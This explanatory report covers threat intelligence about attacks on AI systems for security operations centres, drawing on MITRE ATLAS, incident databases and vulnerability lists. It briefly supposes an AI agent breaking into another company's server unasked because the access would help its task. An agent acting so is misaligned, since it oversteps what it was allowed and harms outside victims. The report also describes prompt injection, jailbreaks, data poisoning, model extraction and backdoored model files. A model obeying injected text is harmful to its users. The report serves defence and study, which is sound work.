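# Threat intelligence about attacks on AI systems and its use in security operations

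## What threat intelligence is and how attacks on AI systems differ

Threat intelligence is analysed evidence about attackers, their methods and their tools, which defenders collect to decide what to detect, block or repair. Its main users work in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to alerts. The practice developed around office networks, servers and malicious software. Now that companies run language models and other AI systems, attackers have new targets, and researchers, security firms and public bodies also publish intelligence about those attacks. Most of it uses the vocabulary of the older practice.

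### How an IP address becomes an alert

Suppose an analyst at a bank finds malicious software on a laptop. The network log shows the laptop connecting to the same unfamiliar IP address every few minutes. Each logged connection is an observable, a recorded fact with no judgement attached. The analyst takes the software apart, concludes that the attackers send their commands from a server at that address, and records the address with that conclusion. The bank now has an indicator, which is a pattern in observables that an analyst judges to signal an attack.

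The bank passes the indicator to a feed, a source that repeatedly delivers threat intelligence, usually in a machine-readable format such as STIX. A hospital's SOC subscribes to the feed. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says a subscriber should next verify that the data is intact and comes from its stated source, extract the indicators that matter to its organization, and rank them by importance and by confidence in the source. The hospital then loads the address into the software that searches its logs. Three days later, one of its computers connects to that address, and the software raises an alert.

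The alert might still be wrong. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, points out that the address may belong to a legitimate server that attackers have broken into but that still does its normal work, or to a cloud provider that regularly moves addresses between customers. So the hospital's analyst checks which program opened the connection and what it sent. If the intrusion is real, the SOC isolates the computer, blocks the address and searches older logs for earlier connections, which may yield further indicators to share. Some organisations would have blocked the address as soon as they received it and accepted occasionally losing harmless traffic. Johnson and colleagues observe that others care so much about keeping services available that they only monitor suspicious connections.

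All of this depends on the context supplied with the address. Paine considers an indicator of little use without context, which might include the attacker concerned, the address's role in the attack, the date it was last seen and its expected lifetime. Attackers eventually abandon the server, and the SOC then has to delete the indicator or deal with false alarms.

### The Pyramid of Pain

The security analyst David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, which SecurityWeek dates to 2013, ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change once defenders know about them. An IP address, for example, is easy to replace.

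File hashes are at the bottom of the pyramid. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. In *The Pyramid of Pain*, a set of conference slides, Bianco (2014) calls hashes the highest-confidence indicators but probably the least useful. IP addresses come next, and an attacker can get a new one by using a VPN or an open proxy. Domain names are above them and usually require registration and a fee. The artefacts that an attack leaves on a network or a machine, such as a misspelt browser name in a web request, rank higher, and the attacker's tools rank higher still. Bianco describes a response team that encountered the same tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily alter the part that handled network traffic, but the signal that kept the connection alive came from a different part, which never changed. Once the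 team noticed this, it could detect the tool reliably.

Tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, are at the top. A technique describes how attackers reach a goal. In Bianco's example, attackers gather stolen data before removing it. They encrypt it, split it into files of exactly 650,000 bytes and copy the files over Windows file sharing. To evade a rule that detects this behaviour, they would have to learn a different method.

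The lower levels are still useful to a SOC. Paine notes that precision tends to fall higher up the pyramid. A good hash produces effectively no false alarms, while a tool's distinctive web request may match legitimate software that uses the same library. Attackers also don't always change what they could, and a small firm can load a list of hashes without employing anyone able to study techniques. Paine adds that the exact relation between effort for the attacker, durability and precision still needs research, so the pyramid is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. Practitioners still build on it. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for writing detections that starts from Bianco's ranking and was released by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense in 2023.

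### What attackers can aim at in an AI system

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment, where developers fit the model to data, and an operation environment, where an application feeds the model inputs, retrieves documents for it and connects it to other systems through plugins. A SOC can usefully split these environments further, because each part leaves traces in a different place.

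| Part | An attack on it | The trace |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Submitting doctored samples to a service that keeps learning from its users | A run of similar submissions, followed by errors on one kind of input |
| Model file | Publishing a model whose file runs hidden code when someone loads it | The file's hash, the repository's name, the address that the code contacts |
| Serving software | Exploiting a flaw in the program that runs the model and answers requests | Odd requests in the web log, an unexpected process on the server |
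| Prompt and retrieved content | Hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read | The page itself and the text that reached the model |
| Tools | Getting the model to email a confidential file to an outsider | A tool call that no user asked for |
| Credentials | Using a stolen API key, the secret string that identifies a customer to a model provider | Requests from unfamiliar addresses, a jump in the bill |

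A SOC already knows how to handle hashes, web logs and suspicious logins. Prompts, retrieved pages and tool calls are different because they exist only in the AI application's records. If the application's operator didn't keep those records, the SOC can't search them for known malicious prompts, however good its intelligence is.

Some attacks in the table have more documented real cases than others. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes poisoning (the corruption of training data or of a model) as difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. It still lists three documented examples. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. And someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family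 through a virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal service misclassify that family. In all three cases, the model kept learning from new data after its release. A company that buys a finished model and never retrains it avoids that risk, but it still depends on the data its supplier used for training.

Some attacks on AI systems look much like ordinary use. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well. To the provider, this looks like a customer using the model heavily. Providers can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but NIST warns that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

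### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* gives NIST's earlier definition of direct prompt injection, in which a user enters a prompt that causes the model to perform unintended or unauthorised actions. A jailbreak is a type of direct prompt injection that gets a model past the restrictions on what it may produce. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and they take effect when the model reads it for someone else.

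These applications are vulnerable because the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved page all reach the model as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the page only as material to read. According to SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, researchers used an indirect injection to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize. That demonstration was harmless, but if a model can send email or run code, an attacker could use the same method to steal files.

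An analyst who gets a prompt injection alert needs to know whether the injection was direct or indirect to work out whom to suspect. In a direct injection, the attacker probably owns or stole the account used to type the prompt. If the injection was indirect, the account belongs to the victim, and suspending it would punish the wrong person. The useful indicators in that case are the page or email that carried the injection and whoever put it there.

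Bianco's ranking applies fairly well to prompts. An attacker can reword an injected sentence in seconds, so a rule that matches its exact wording is about as fragile as one that matches a file hash. The attacker's goal is harder to change. An attacker who wants a confidential file has to get the model to fetch it and send it somewhere, so a rule that detects that sequence of tool calls would work however the request is phrased. It would also occasionally flag an employee with a good reason to send a file, which is the loss of precision that Paine describes.

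### Attacks on AI, misuse of AI, and agents that attack unasked

Published reports on "AI threats" mix several kinds of event. In an attack on an AI system, the target is a model, its data, its tools, its accounts or the software that runs it. Misuse of an AI system means using it to attack or defraud someone else, as when a criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails. Sometimes an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) attacks a system without being told to, for instance by breaking into another company's server because the access would help it finish its task.

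Threat intelligence usually profiles a human adversary with motives and habits, an approach that doesn't fit an AI agent that attacks without anyone ordering it to. The victim's logs may look like those of any other intrusion, while the agent's operator holds the records that explain why it attacked. An agent that attacks because of an injected prompt is a different case, because someone gave it the order.

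Mixing attacks on AI with attacks that use AI goes back to respectable sources. NIST's earlier edition had a category of "abuse", which, according to SC Magazine, covered the use of AI tools to produce phishing emails or malware. The 2025 edition uses "misuse enablement" instead, in which attackers try to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. Cisco describes their aim as output that could harm others. The newer wording is better, because defeating a model's restrictions is an attack on the model, whatever the attacker does afterwards. But a scheme organized by attackers' goals can count the same attack more than once. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that NIST's scheme describes identical attacks under both "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs", and gives model poisoning three separate identifiers, so they sort attacks by method instead.

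A single incident can involve both attacks on an AI system and misuse of it, as when a criminal steals a model account and uses it to write malware. Taking over the account is an attack on an AI system, because the account is the target and its owner pays the bill. If the criminal then needs a jailbreak to make the model cooperate, that is a second attack, on the model's restrictions. Writing the malware is misuse, and would be even if the criminal had paid for the account. The malware's victims face an ordinary intrusion, and it matters little to them who or what wrote the code.

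Different defenders hold the evidence at each step. The account's owner can look for requests from unfamiliar addresses and revoke the key. The model provider can see the prompts. The malware's victims need a file hash or, better, a description of its behaviour. Detecting the key theft is largely not specific to AI, because thieves steal keys to all sorts of cloud services in the same way, and existing rules for stolen credentials should catch a good part of it. However, a key to a model may also give access to stored conversations and connected tools, which matters when deciding what to protect.

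### How intelligence for AI differs from the conventional kind

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from the telecoms company Orange's research unit in Poland, gives the fullest direct comparison. It finds differences in what defenders protect, how it fails and how attacks unfold. Besides the networks, servers and software that conventional intelligence covers, intelligence for AI must also cover training datasets, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architectures, programming interfaces and the pipelines that serve answers. Defenders face poisoning, hidden backdoors, prompt injection, inputs crafted to cause errors, and attacks that reconstruct training data from a model, rather than classic programming flaws such as buffer overflows and SQL injection. The attacks also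 have their own phases: searching for machine-learning files, poisoning during training, planting a backdoor, evading the model once it runs, and copying it. MITRE's catalogue ATLAS describes many of these.

The comparison is convincing on assets and weaknesses but thinner on indicators, which matter most to a SOC. The review calls for new kinds of indicators, such as suspicious weights, unusual patterns in datasets and altered training scripts, but leaves defining and testing them for future work. Its concrete examples all come from cases of malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and they are file hashes, repository names and IP addresses, which threat feeds could already carry ten years ago.

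Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashing as a way around the fragility of hashes. It gives similar files similar fingerprints, so a search would still find a slightly altered copy of a known malicious model. Deep hashing, a more ambitious version, extracts features such as weights or architecture, encodes them as a string of bits, and counts the positions at which two strings differ. Both methods come from other fields, including malware analysis, and the review reports no trial of either on malicious models.

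It also blurs the distinction between attacks on AI and misuse of AI. Its chapter on threats covers AI-written malware, phishing and deepfakes before attacks on models, and only the second half is useful to a SOC that has to protect a chatbot.

### What to ask of a source

Krawczyk and colleagues quote two counts of attacks on AI systems. Olutimehin and colleagues counted 500 adversarial attacks in a dataset under ATLAS's name, while Tidjon and Khomh counted 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The counts were published three years apart, which may explain part of the gap, but anyone citing the larger number would first need to know what counts as one attack and who observed it. Anonymity makes this harder, and Johnson and colleagues warn that when the original sources are unknown, a recipient can't tell whether several reports confirm each other or repeat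 a single observation.

The Bing injection and the poisoning of Tay both prove that an attack is possible. Only the Tay case is evidence that outsiders carried one out, because it happened on a public service, while the Bing injection took place in a researchers' demonstration.

The usefulness of threat intelligence also depends on how and when its claims were checked. The Orange review reproduces a table from the security firm NSFOCUS of four IP addresses linked to malicious models. Two of them have no recorded attack dates and belong to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea. For a third, the latest recorded attack was in December 2019. A SOC that blocked all four today might cut off a university without stopping any attackers.

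Finally, pieces of threat intelligence differ in what a defender can do with them. A defender can add a hash to a blocklist right away. To use the description of a technique, someone has to turn it into a rule, and the rule needs telemetry (the logs and measurements that a running system produces) to search. A news story about an unnamed company's chatbot may offer nothing to act on, even if it is accurate.

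## Catalogues of techniques and incidents

A SOC protecting an AI system for the first time needs a list of what could go wrong, and three public catalogues offer one. ATLAS describes attackers' methods, the AI Incident Database collects events in which AI systems caused harm, and AVID records weaknesses in models and datasets. ATLAS is by far the most useful to a SOC, but people often wrongly cite its totals as counts of attacks.

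### How ATLAS is built

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do inside ordinary computer networks. ATLAS copies its design. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training firm CyberDefenders, MITRE built ATLAS with Microsoft and other contributors, first as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in 2020 and then under its present name in 2021.

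ATLAS has four main kinds of entry: tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. A tactic is a goal that attackers pursue at some stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques for achieving it, many of which have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure, and a case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. A sub-technique's number starts with the number of its technique. For example, AML.T0010 is the compromise of an AI supply chain, and AML.T0010.003 is the compromise of a model in that chain.

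Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers the attacker's level of access to a model, from sending it queries to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model to practise on. MITRE (2026) notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it hard to counter. A SOC will therefore have no telemetry for that offline work, however carefully it logs its own systems.

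The data file also lists each technique's platforms (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise") and its matching ATT&CK number, if there is one. The use of stolen accounts, for example, is AML.T0012 in ATLAS and T1078 in ATT&CK. A SOC that already has rules for T1078 can extend them to its AI model accounts.

### How large it is, and why it grows

MITRE's 2026.07 release keeps the 16 tactics and has entries dated up to 31 July 2026. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques in the May release, or roughly 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. EC-Council, a certification body, also counts 57 case studies, as well as 35 mitigations, but calls all 170 entries "techniques". The July release has at least one more sub-technique, AML.T0018.003, which MITRE created on 31 July.

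Version 5.4.0 of MITRE ATLAS, from February 2026, reportedly had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, but those figures are probably out of date. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites MITRE's changelog for the same totals in version 5.1.0, from November 2025. A reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* lists techniques that MITRE added in 5.4.0, including "Escape to Host", so the total should have risen. According to the page, its counts come mainly from Vectra AI rather than from MITRE.

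In the table below, the first row comes from MITRE's launch notes (2021), the second from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the others from Vectra AI and CyberDefenders.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

Much of the catalogue's growth reflects how many people were writing entries, rather than a rise in attacks. In September 2025, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents and developed with the security company Zenity, but only one case study. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to a project with staff from 16 companies, including banks, security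 firms and Microsoft.

Entries also change their names and their positions in the catalogue. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of the May data, lists "Publish Poisoned Datasets" as a technique. By July it had become a sub-technique, AML.T0115.000, under a broader heading for poisoned AI artefacts. Anyone who labels a report or an alert with an ATLAS number should also record the release.

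### From a report to technique numbers

The cloud security company Sysdig published a report on LLMjacking, its term for attacks that use stolen cloud credentials to access language models at someone else's expense. MITRE made a case study of such attacks, AML.CS0030, and its data file cites the report.

An analyst splits such an attack into steps and gives each a technique number. The thief logs in with a real customer's credentials, which is AML.T0012, Valid Accounts, an entry that explicitly includes API keys. The thief then queries the model through its programming interface, AML.T0040, and sells access through a proxy service that passes buyers' requests to the model through the stolen accounts. This last step is AML.T0008.005, AI Service Proxies, for which MITRE cites Sysdig.

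MITRE wrote the entry for that last number from the buyer's side. It belongs to the technique of acquiring infrastructure and describes criminals who use a proxy service to copy a model through its answers, generate malicious commands or write targeted phishing messages. Copying the model is an attack on an AI system, while the other two are misuse. A single report about stolen accounts can therefore support entries on both attacks and misuse, and a SOC that counts ATLAS numbers in its incident records will count the two together unless someone separates them.

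A numbered entry describes a method in general terms, without the addresses, dates or log lines that a victim might search for. If analysts find AML.T0008.005 in a report and want to know whether the same group has used their own company's accounts, they have to go back to the original investigation.

### What the maturity labels mean

Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled techniques in ATLAS by the evidence that they work. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack staged by security testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. *Realized* means an attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI system. Visitors to the ATLAS website can filter the matrix by these labels.

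The first 52 entries in the July 2026 file, from AML.T0000 to AML.T0020, divide as follows.

| Label | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 6 | Tampering with the hardware supply chain (AML.T0010.000); working out which family a model belongs to (AML.T0014) |
| Demonstrated | 22 | Copying a model by querying it (AML.T0005.001); overwriting a company's stored software image with a doctored one (AML.T0010.004) |
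| Realized | 24 | Hiding malware in a model file (AML.T0018.002); poisoning training data (AML.T0020) |

These entries make up a little under a third of the catalogue and lean towards reconnaissance, preparation and supply-chain attacks. Jailbreaks, for instance, have a higher ID number (AML.T0054) and are not among them. It is therefore unsafe to assume that nearly half of the whole catalogue is Realized.

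Seven of the 24 Realized entries apply only to the "Enterprise" platform. They include renting infrastructure, buying consumer hardware, using stolen accounts and obtaining a generative AI tool, perhaps to write phishing emails. Attackers do all of these things, but none of these involves doing anything to a model that a conventional SOC would find unfamiliar.

A label on a technique doesn't carry over to its sub-techniques either. AML.T0018, Manipulate AI Model, is Realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, embedding malware in a model file, has that label. The other three are Demonstrated: changing a model's weights to alter its behaviour, changing its architecture, and changing the logic that assembles its prompts. A vendor could truthfully say that attackers have used AML.T0018 while selling protection against altered weights, for which MITRE records no real incident, so customers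 need the sub-technique's full number to check the claim.

The labels reflect what people have published, not how difficult a technique is. MITRE gives the lowest label, Feasible, to reading a company's technical blogs (AML.T0000.002), although any attacker with a browser can do it. Presumably nobody has documented a case in which an attacker did so before attacking an AI system. Attacks that victims never noticed or never disclosed can't raise a technique's label.

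A single incident is enough for MITRE to rate a technique as Realized. It gives poisoned agent tools (AML.T0010.005) that rating and cites one report, by the security company Koi, as evidence that attackers have stolen private data this way. The tool was an MCP server, a program that connects an AI agent to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The entry doesn't record how many people were affected or whether anyone has repeated the attack. The definition of Realized has no time limit, so a technique that attackers tried once and abandoned would keep its label.

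The labels are still better than nothing for setting priorities. A team with time for ten techniques should generally prefer those that attackers have used, but it shouldn't treat the "Realized" label as a measure of how likely an attack is.

### Real attacks and exercises among the case studies

CyberDefenders describes the 57 case studies as "real attacks on real systems", but its opening example is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own red team attacked one of the company's real systems. In CyberDefenders' account, the testers queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the original approve requests that it should have refused. In ATLAS terms, they copied the model (AML.T0005.001), crafted misleading data (AML.T0043) and evaded the model (AML.T0015).

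MITRE's own wording has encouraged the confusion. A MITRE fact sheet describes the site's contents as "real-world reported case studies". When MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, CTID (2024), announced a batch of new cases, it described them more precisely as based on real attacks or realistic red-team exercises.

The total of 57 case studies includes both exercises and real attacks, so it is an upper limit on the number of real attacks documented. The corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay was one of the real attacks. A SOC may learn more about how an attack works from an exercise, since the testers can record every step and have no reason to hide any. But an exercise doesn't show who would want to carry out the attack, or whether anyone has tried.

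### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is organized around harm rather than attackers. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it with help from volunteers. Contributors submit published accounts, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. Krawczyk and colleagues cite 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

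Grouping the reports prevents the most obvious double counting, though several articles may still rely on one press release. The database defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and has a field for the "alleged deployer", the organisation said to have been running the system.

Most entries aren't about attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a sudden market crash, and a face recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest, all of which can happen without an attacker. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, one of the schemes used to classify the entries, sets out four conditions for an AI harm, and none of them involves an attacker: someone suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue occurred, an AI system was involved, and the harm is directly linked to that system's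 behaviour.

The reliance on news coverage probably skews the collection further. A wrongful arrest has a victim who can talk to a journalist, and it often leads to a court case. When someone copies a company's model by querying it, the thief may be the only person who knows, unless the company's engineers notice.

A count of security incidents would be valuable, and the database's optional classifications for attacker intent, type of failure and sector affected could provide the necessary information. But Krawczyk and colleagues found that volunteers fill them in inconsistently and that most reports have only basic fields, such as title, date and description. Filtering by attacker intent would therefore miss any unclassified attack. Tidjon and Khomh's count of 89 scenarios can't be used instead, because it includes cases from ATLAS.

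Goals, Methods and Failures, another classification scheme for the database, connects what a system was for, which AI method it used and why it failed. It also lets annotators state how confident they are and attach the passage that supports their judgement, a feature that security catalogues could usefully copy. Readers can then see whether "insufficient training data" was an established cause or a guess from a short news story.

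A SOC can use the database to find precedents. If a company plans to let a chatbot approve refunds, a search may turn up a similar system that went wrong and show what the failure cost. The database is a poor source of information about attackers' methods, because the journalists who wrote the underlying articles rarely had access to logs.

### AVID

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, sounds closer to what a SOC needs. It separates vulnerabilities, which are general weaknesses, from reports, which are concrete examples of them. Contributors submit the entries, and each gets a number and a short description.

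Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's public site, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. They also found ten reports: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. These figures imply that AVID had added no vulnerabilities for more than two years. The reviewers take the two 2025 reports as a sign that the project is still active, which is reasonable. They also suggest that threat intelligence platforms could include AVID in their feeds, but ten reports in four years would add very little to those feeds.

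The entries also use "vulnerability" more broadly than a SOC does. AVID sorts risks into security, ethics and performance. The security category covers familiar risks such as data poisoning, stolen models and compromised software. But one of the two reports from 2025 describes bias in a sentiment classifier, which rated a neutral sentence about where a film was made differently depending on the country named. A company that uses the model to sort customer comments should know about this defect, but there is no attacker for a SOC to detect. The report is also based on a tweet from March 2022, so AVID recorded the problem about three years after someone had described it publicly.

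AVID also sorts the same risks by stage of development, from defining the business problem to deployment, which helps developers decide who should fix a weakness. Krawczyk and colleagues state that AVID doesn't currently cover deployment, but the report on the film sentence is labelled "Deployment". With so few entries, it is hard to tell how consistently contributors apply the scheme.

### Planning with a catalogue

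ATLAS is useful as a shared vocabulary. Suppose a bank's SOC, its chatbot developers and an outside testing firm all discuss "tool abuse". One may mean a poisoned tool that the bank installed, and another may mean a harmless tool that an injected prompt misuses. The ATLAS identifier AML.T0010.005 refers only to the first. The bank can also use the identifier to compare its findings with another company's without exchanging confidential details.

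It also helps find gaps. Say the bank's chatbot runs on a model from an outside provider, looks up documents and can send email. The SOC can skip the techniques that apply only to predictive AI and start with Realized techniques such as poisoned agent tools and stolen accounts. For each, it notes which log would show the attack and whether anyone keeps that log. CyberDefenders claims that most teams who do this discover nobody records model queries or reviews prompts and tool calls. The claim is plausible, but CyberDefenders gives no figures.

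The SOC can then stage an attack to check its notes. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate a prompt injection against a company chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to release the scripts publicly. Detection takes more work, because a SOC must largely write its own rules for AI techniques and map them to ATLAS itself. Version 20 of ATT&CK, dated October 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), includes 703 detection strategies for enterprise systems, whereas MITRE's September 2025 inventory of ATLAS lists nothing comparable. A SOC must also consult both catalogues, because version 20 adds techniques that target AI and techniques that use it.

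The ATLAS matrix can't show how often an attack happens, however much work goes into it, because it records only that a technique exists. The AI Incident Database records what reached the news. Neither includes the number of systems that nobody attacked, so a manager can't use them to find out whether prompt injection is more common than key theft. To estimate how often attacks happen, someone would have to monitor a known number of systems for a known period and count the attacks.

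Catalogues can give early notice of a method, but not of a particular attack. In July 2026, MITRE added AML.T0018.003, which concerns model files that store a template for assembling prompts alongside the weights. By changing only the template, an attacker can add hidden instructions to every later conversation. MITRE rates the technique as Demonstrated, so defenders have learned of it before any recorded criminal use. Such notice should now arrive faster, because MITRE, which published no ATLAS update between March and October 2024, now releases updates monthly and has begun writing rapid reports on major incidents. But the new entry contains no file hash or repository name to search for, so a SOC that reads it can only review where its model files come from and who may change them.

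## Vulnerability records and malicious files

A SOC that reads about a method in ATLAS still has to find out whether its own systems are vulnerable to it. Vulnerability records help because each describes a flaw in a particular product and usually lists the affected versions. When an attacker has planted malicious code in a model or package, researchers instead publish hashes, names and addresses. Security teams used both kinds of intelligence long before language models existed. Both work well for the software around a model but much less well for the model's own behaviour.

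### How a flaw gets its records

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. The researcher Aviral Srivastava found a flaw in it while checking the fix for an earlier flaw of the same type in another part of the program, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. A detailed advisory became widely visible on GitHub on 17 March 2026. Such advisories normally describe the flaw, the affected versions and the fix.

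CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw a standard number. Authorised organisations, including GitHub, Microsoft and many other software makers, assign the numbers and publish a short record for each. The Langflow flaw is CVE-2026-33017. Analysts can use the number to tell that a patch note, a scanner's finding and a news story all concern the same flaw.

OSV, a database and data format that Google launched in 2021, collects advisories from GitHub and other sources and lists the affected versions under the names that package managers use. A program can compare those lists with everything installed in an application, including libraries that the developers never chose themselves. AI applications tend to have many such libraries. For example, LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications reach many companies' models, handles web requests with a library called Starlette. A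 team that looked up only LiteLLM would have underestimated the risk from one of its flaws, CVE-2026-42271. Attackers at first seemed to need a valid key to exploit it, but researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that a flaw in Starlette removed that requirement, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026).

Published details can conflict even for a prominent flaw. For CVE-2026-33017, Help Net Security lists Langflow 1.8.2 and earlier as vulnerable, while Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* (2026) lists 1.8.1 and earlier. Techzine gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) gives 9.8. The scores may come from different assessors or different versions of the scoring system, and either would make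 the flaw a high priority. The disagreement about versions matters more because it leaves unclear whether 1.8.2 is vulnerable, so anyone running that version should install 1.9.0.

### What the NVD no longer adds

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, used to be the place to settle such questions. Its analysts aimed to "enrich" every CVE with a severity score and a list of affected products, which scanners use to match flaws to installed software. NIST gave up that aim on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although the analysts enriched a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, they couldn't clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, so enriching as many again as in 2025 would cover fewer than half.

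NIST still lists every CVE but now gives priority to three groups: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). The last group includes operating systems, web browsers and systems that manage credentials, but it has no category for AI. LiteLLM might qualify because it stores keys to model accounts. An AI tool that no federal agency uses might get priority only after someone had exploited it, too late for defenders who want to patch before the first attack. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a particular CVE, but NIST promises only to schedule requests as resources allow.

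NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE, often the software's maker, has already supplied one. This hardly matters for most flaws, but a separate score from NIST is useful when the maker denies that there is a flaw.

### AI software in the KEV list

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV), a list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The list is available as CSV and JSON files, so a SOC can load it automatically. Each entry sets a deadline for federal agencies to apply the remedy, and other organisations can use these deadlines when setting their own patch priorities.

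KEV has no field for AI, so readers have to find the AI-related entries by recognising product names, and may miss some. The table below lists the AI-related entries identified in CISA's notices, trade reports and change logs up to late November 2026. The 2025 entry comes from SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, and CVE-2026-42208 from thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. The September row comes from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), and the November rows from 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

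| Added to KEV | Product | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248: attackers can run code without logging in |
| March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017: the same result through another part of the program |
| 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208: SQL injection, which lets attackers send commands to a database |
| 8 June 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271: users with a low-privilege key can run commands on the server |
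| 5 August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198: attackers can run code without logging in |
| Early September 2026 | LiteLLM, Kestra (workflow software), Starlette | Part of a batch of seven flaws |
| 9 November 2026 | GPUStack, which manages the processors that run models | CVE-2026-102895: faulty authentication |
| 18 November 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-40217: an unprotected alternate channel |
| 23 November 2026 | MONAI Label, which annotates medical images for training | CVE-2026-133968: attackers can run code through a faulty file path |

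Every entry concerns software around a model, and Kestra and Starlette also serve many applications unrelated to AI. For MONAI Label, Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026) gives a severity of 9.8 and names 0.8.6 as the first safe version. The AI-related entries are still a small part of the list. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions of all kinds between January and 27 November, 45% more than its figure for 2025. About ten of those 324 are in the table.

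A KEV entry is good evidence that an attack happened, but CISA rarely publishes the evidence behind it. Help Net Security found no details of the attacks behind the June LiteLLM entry, and The Hacker News found none for the August Langflow entry. A SOC that wants to look for the same attackers in its own logs needs to get those details from another source.

A flaw's absence from KEV is much weaker evidence about exploitation than its presence. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026, using a rival list kept by his company, VulnCheck. Judging by the table, few of them seem to be in CISA's list. Attackers used two Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027, against VulnCheck's decoy servers, and CISA had added neither when Garrity wrote. VulnCheck sells this kind of data and benefits from having the longer list,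 but the two CVE numbers are specific enough for Langflow users to act on.

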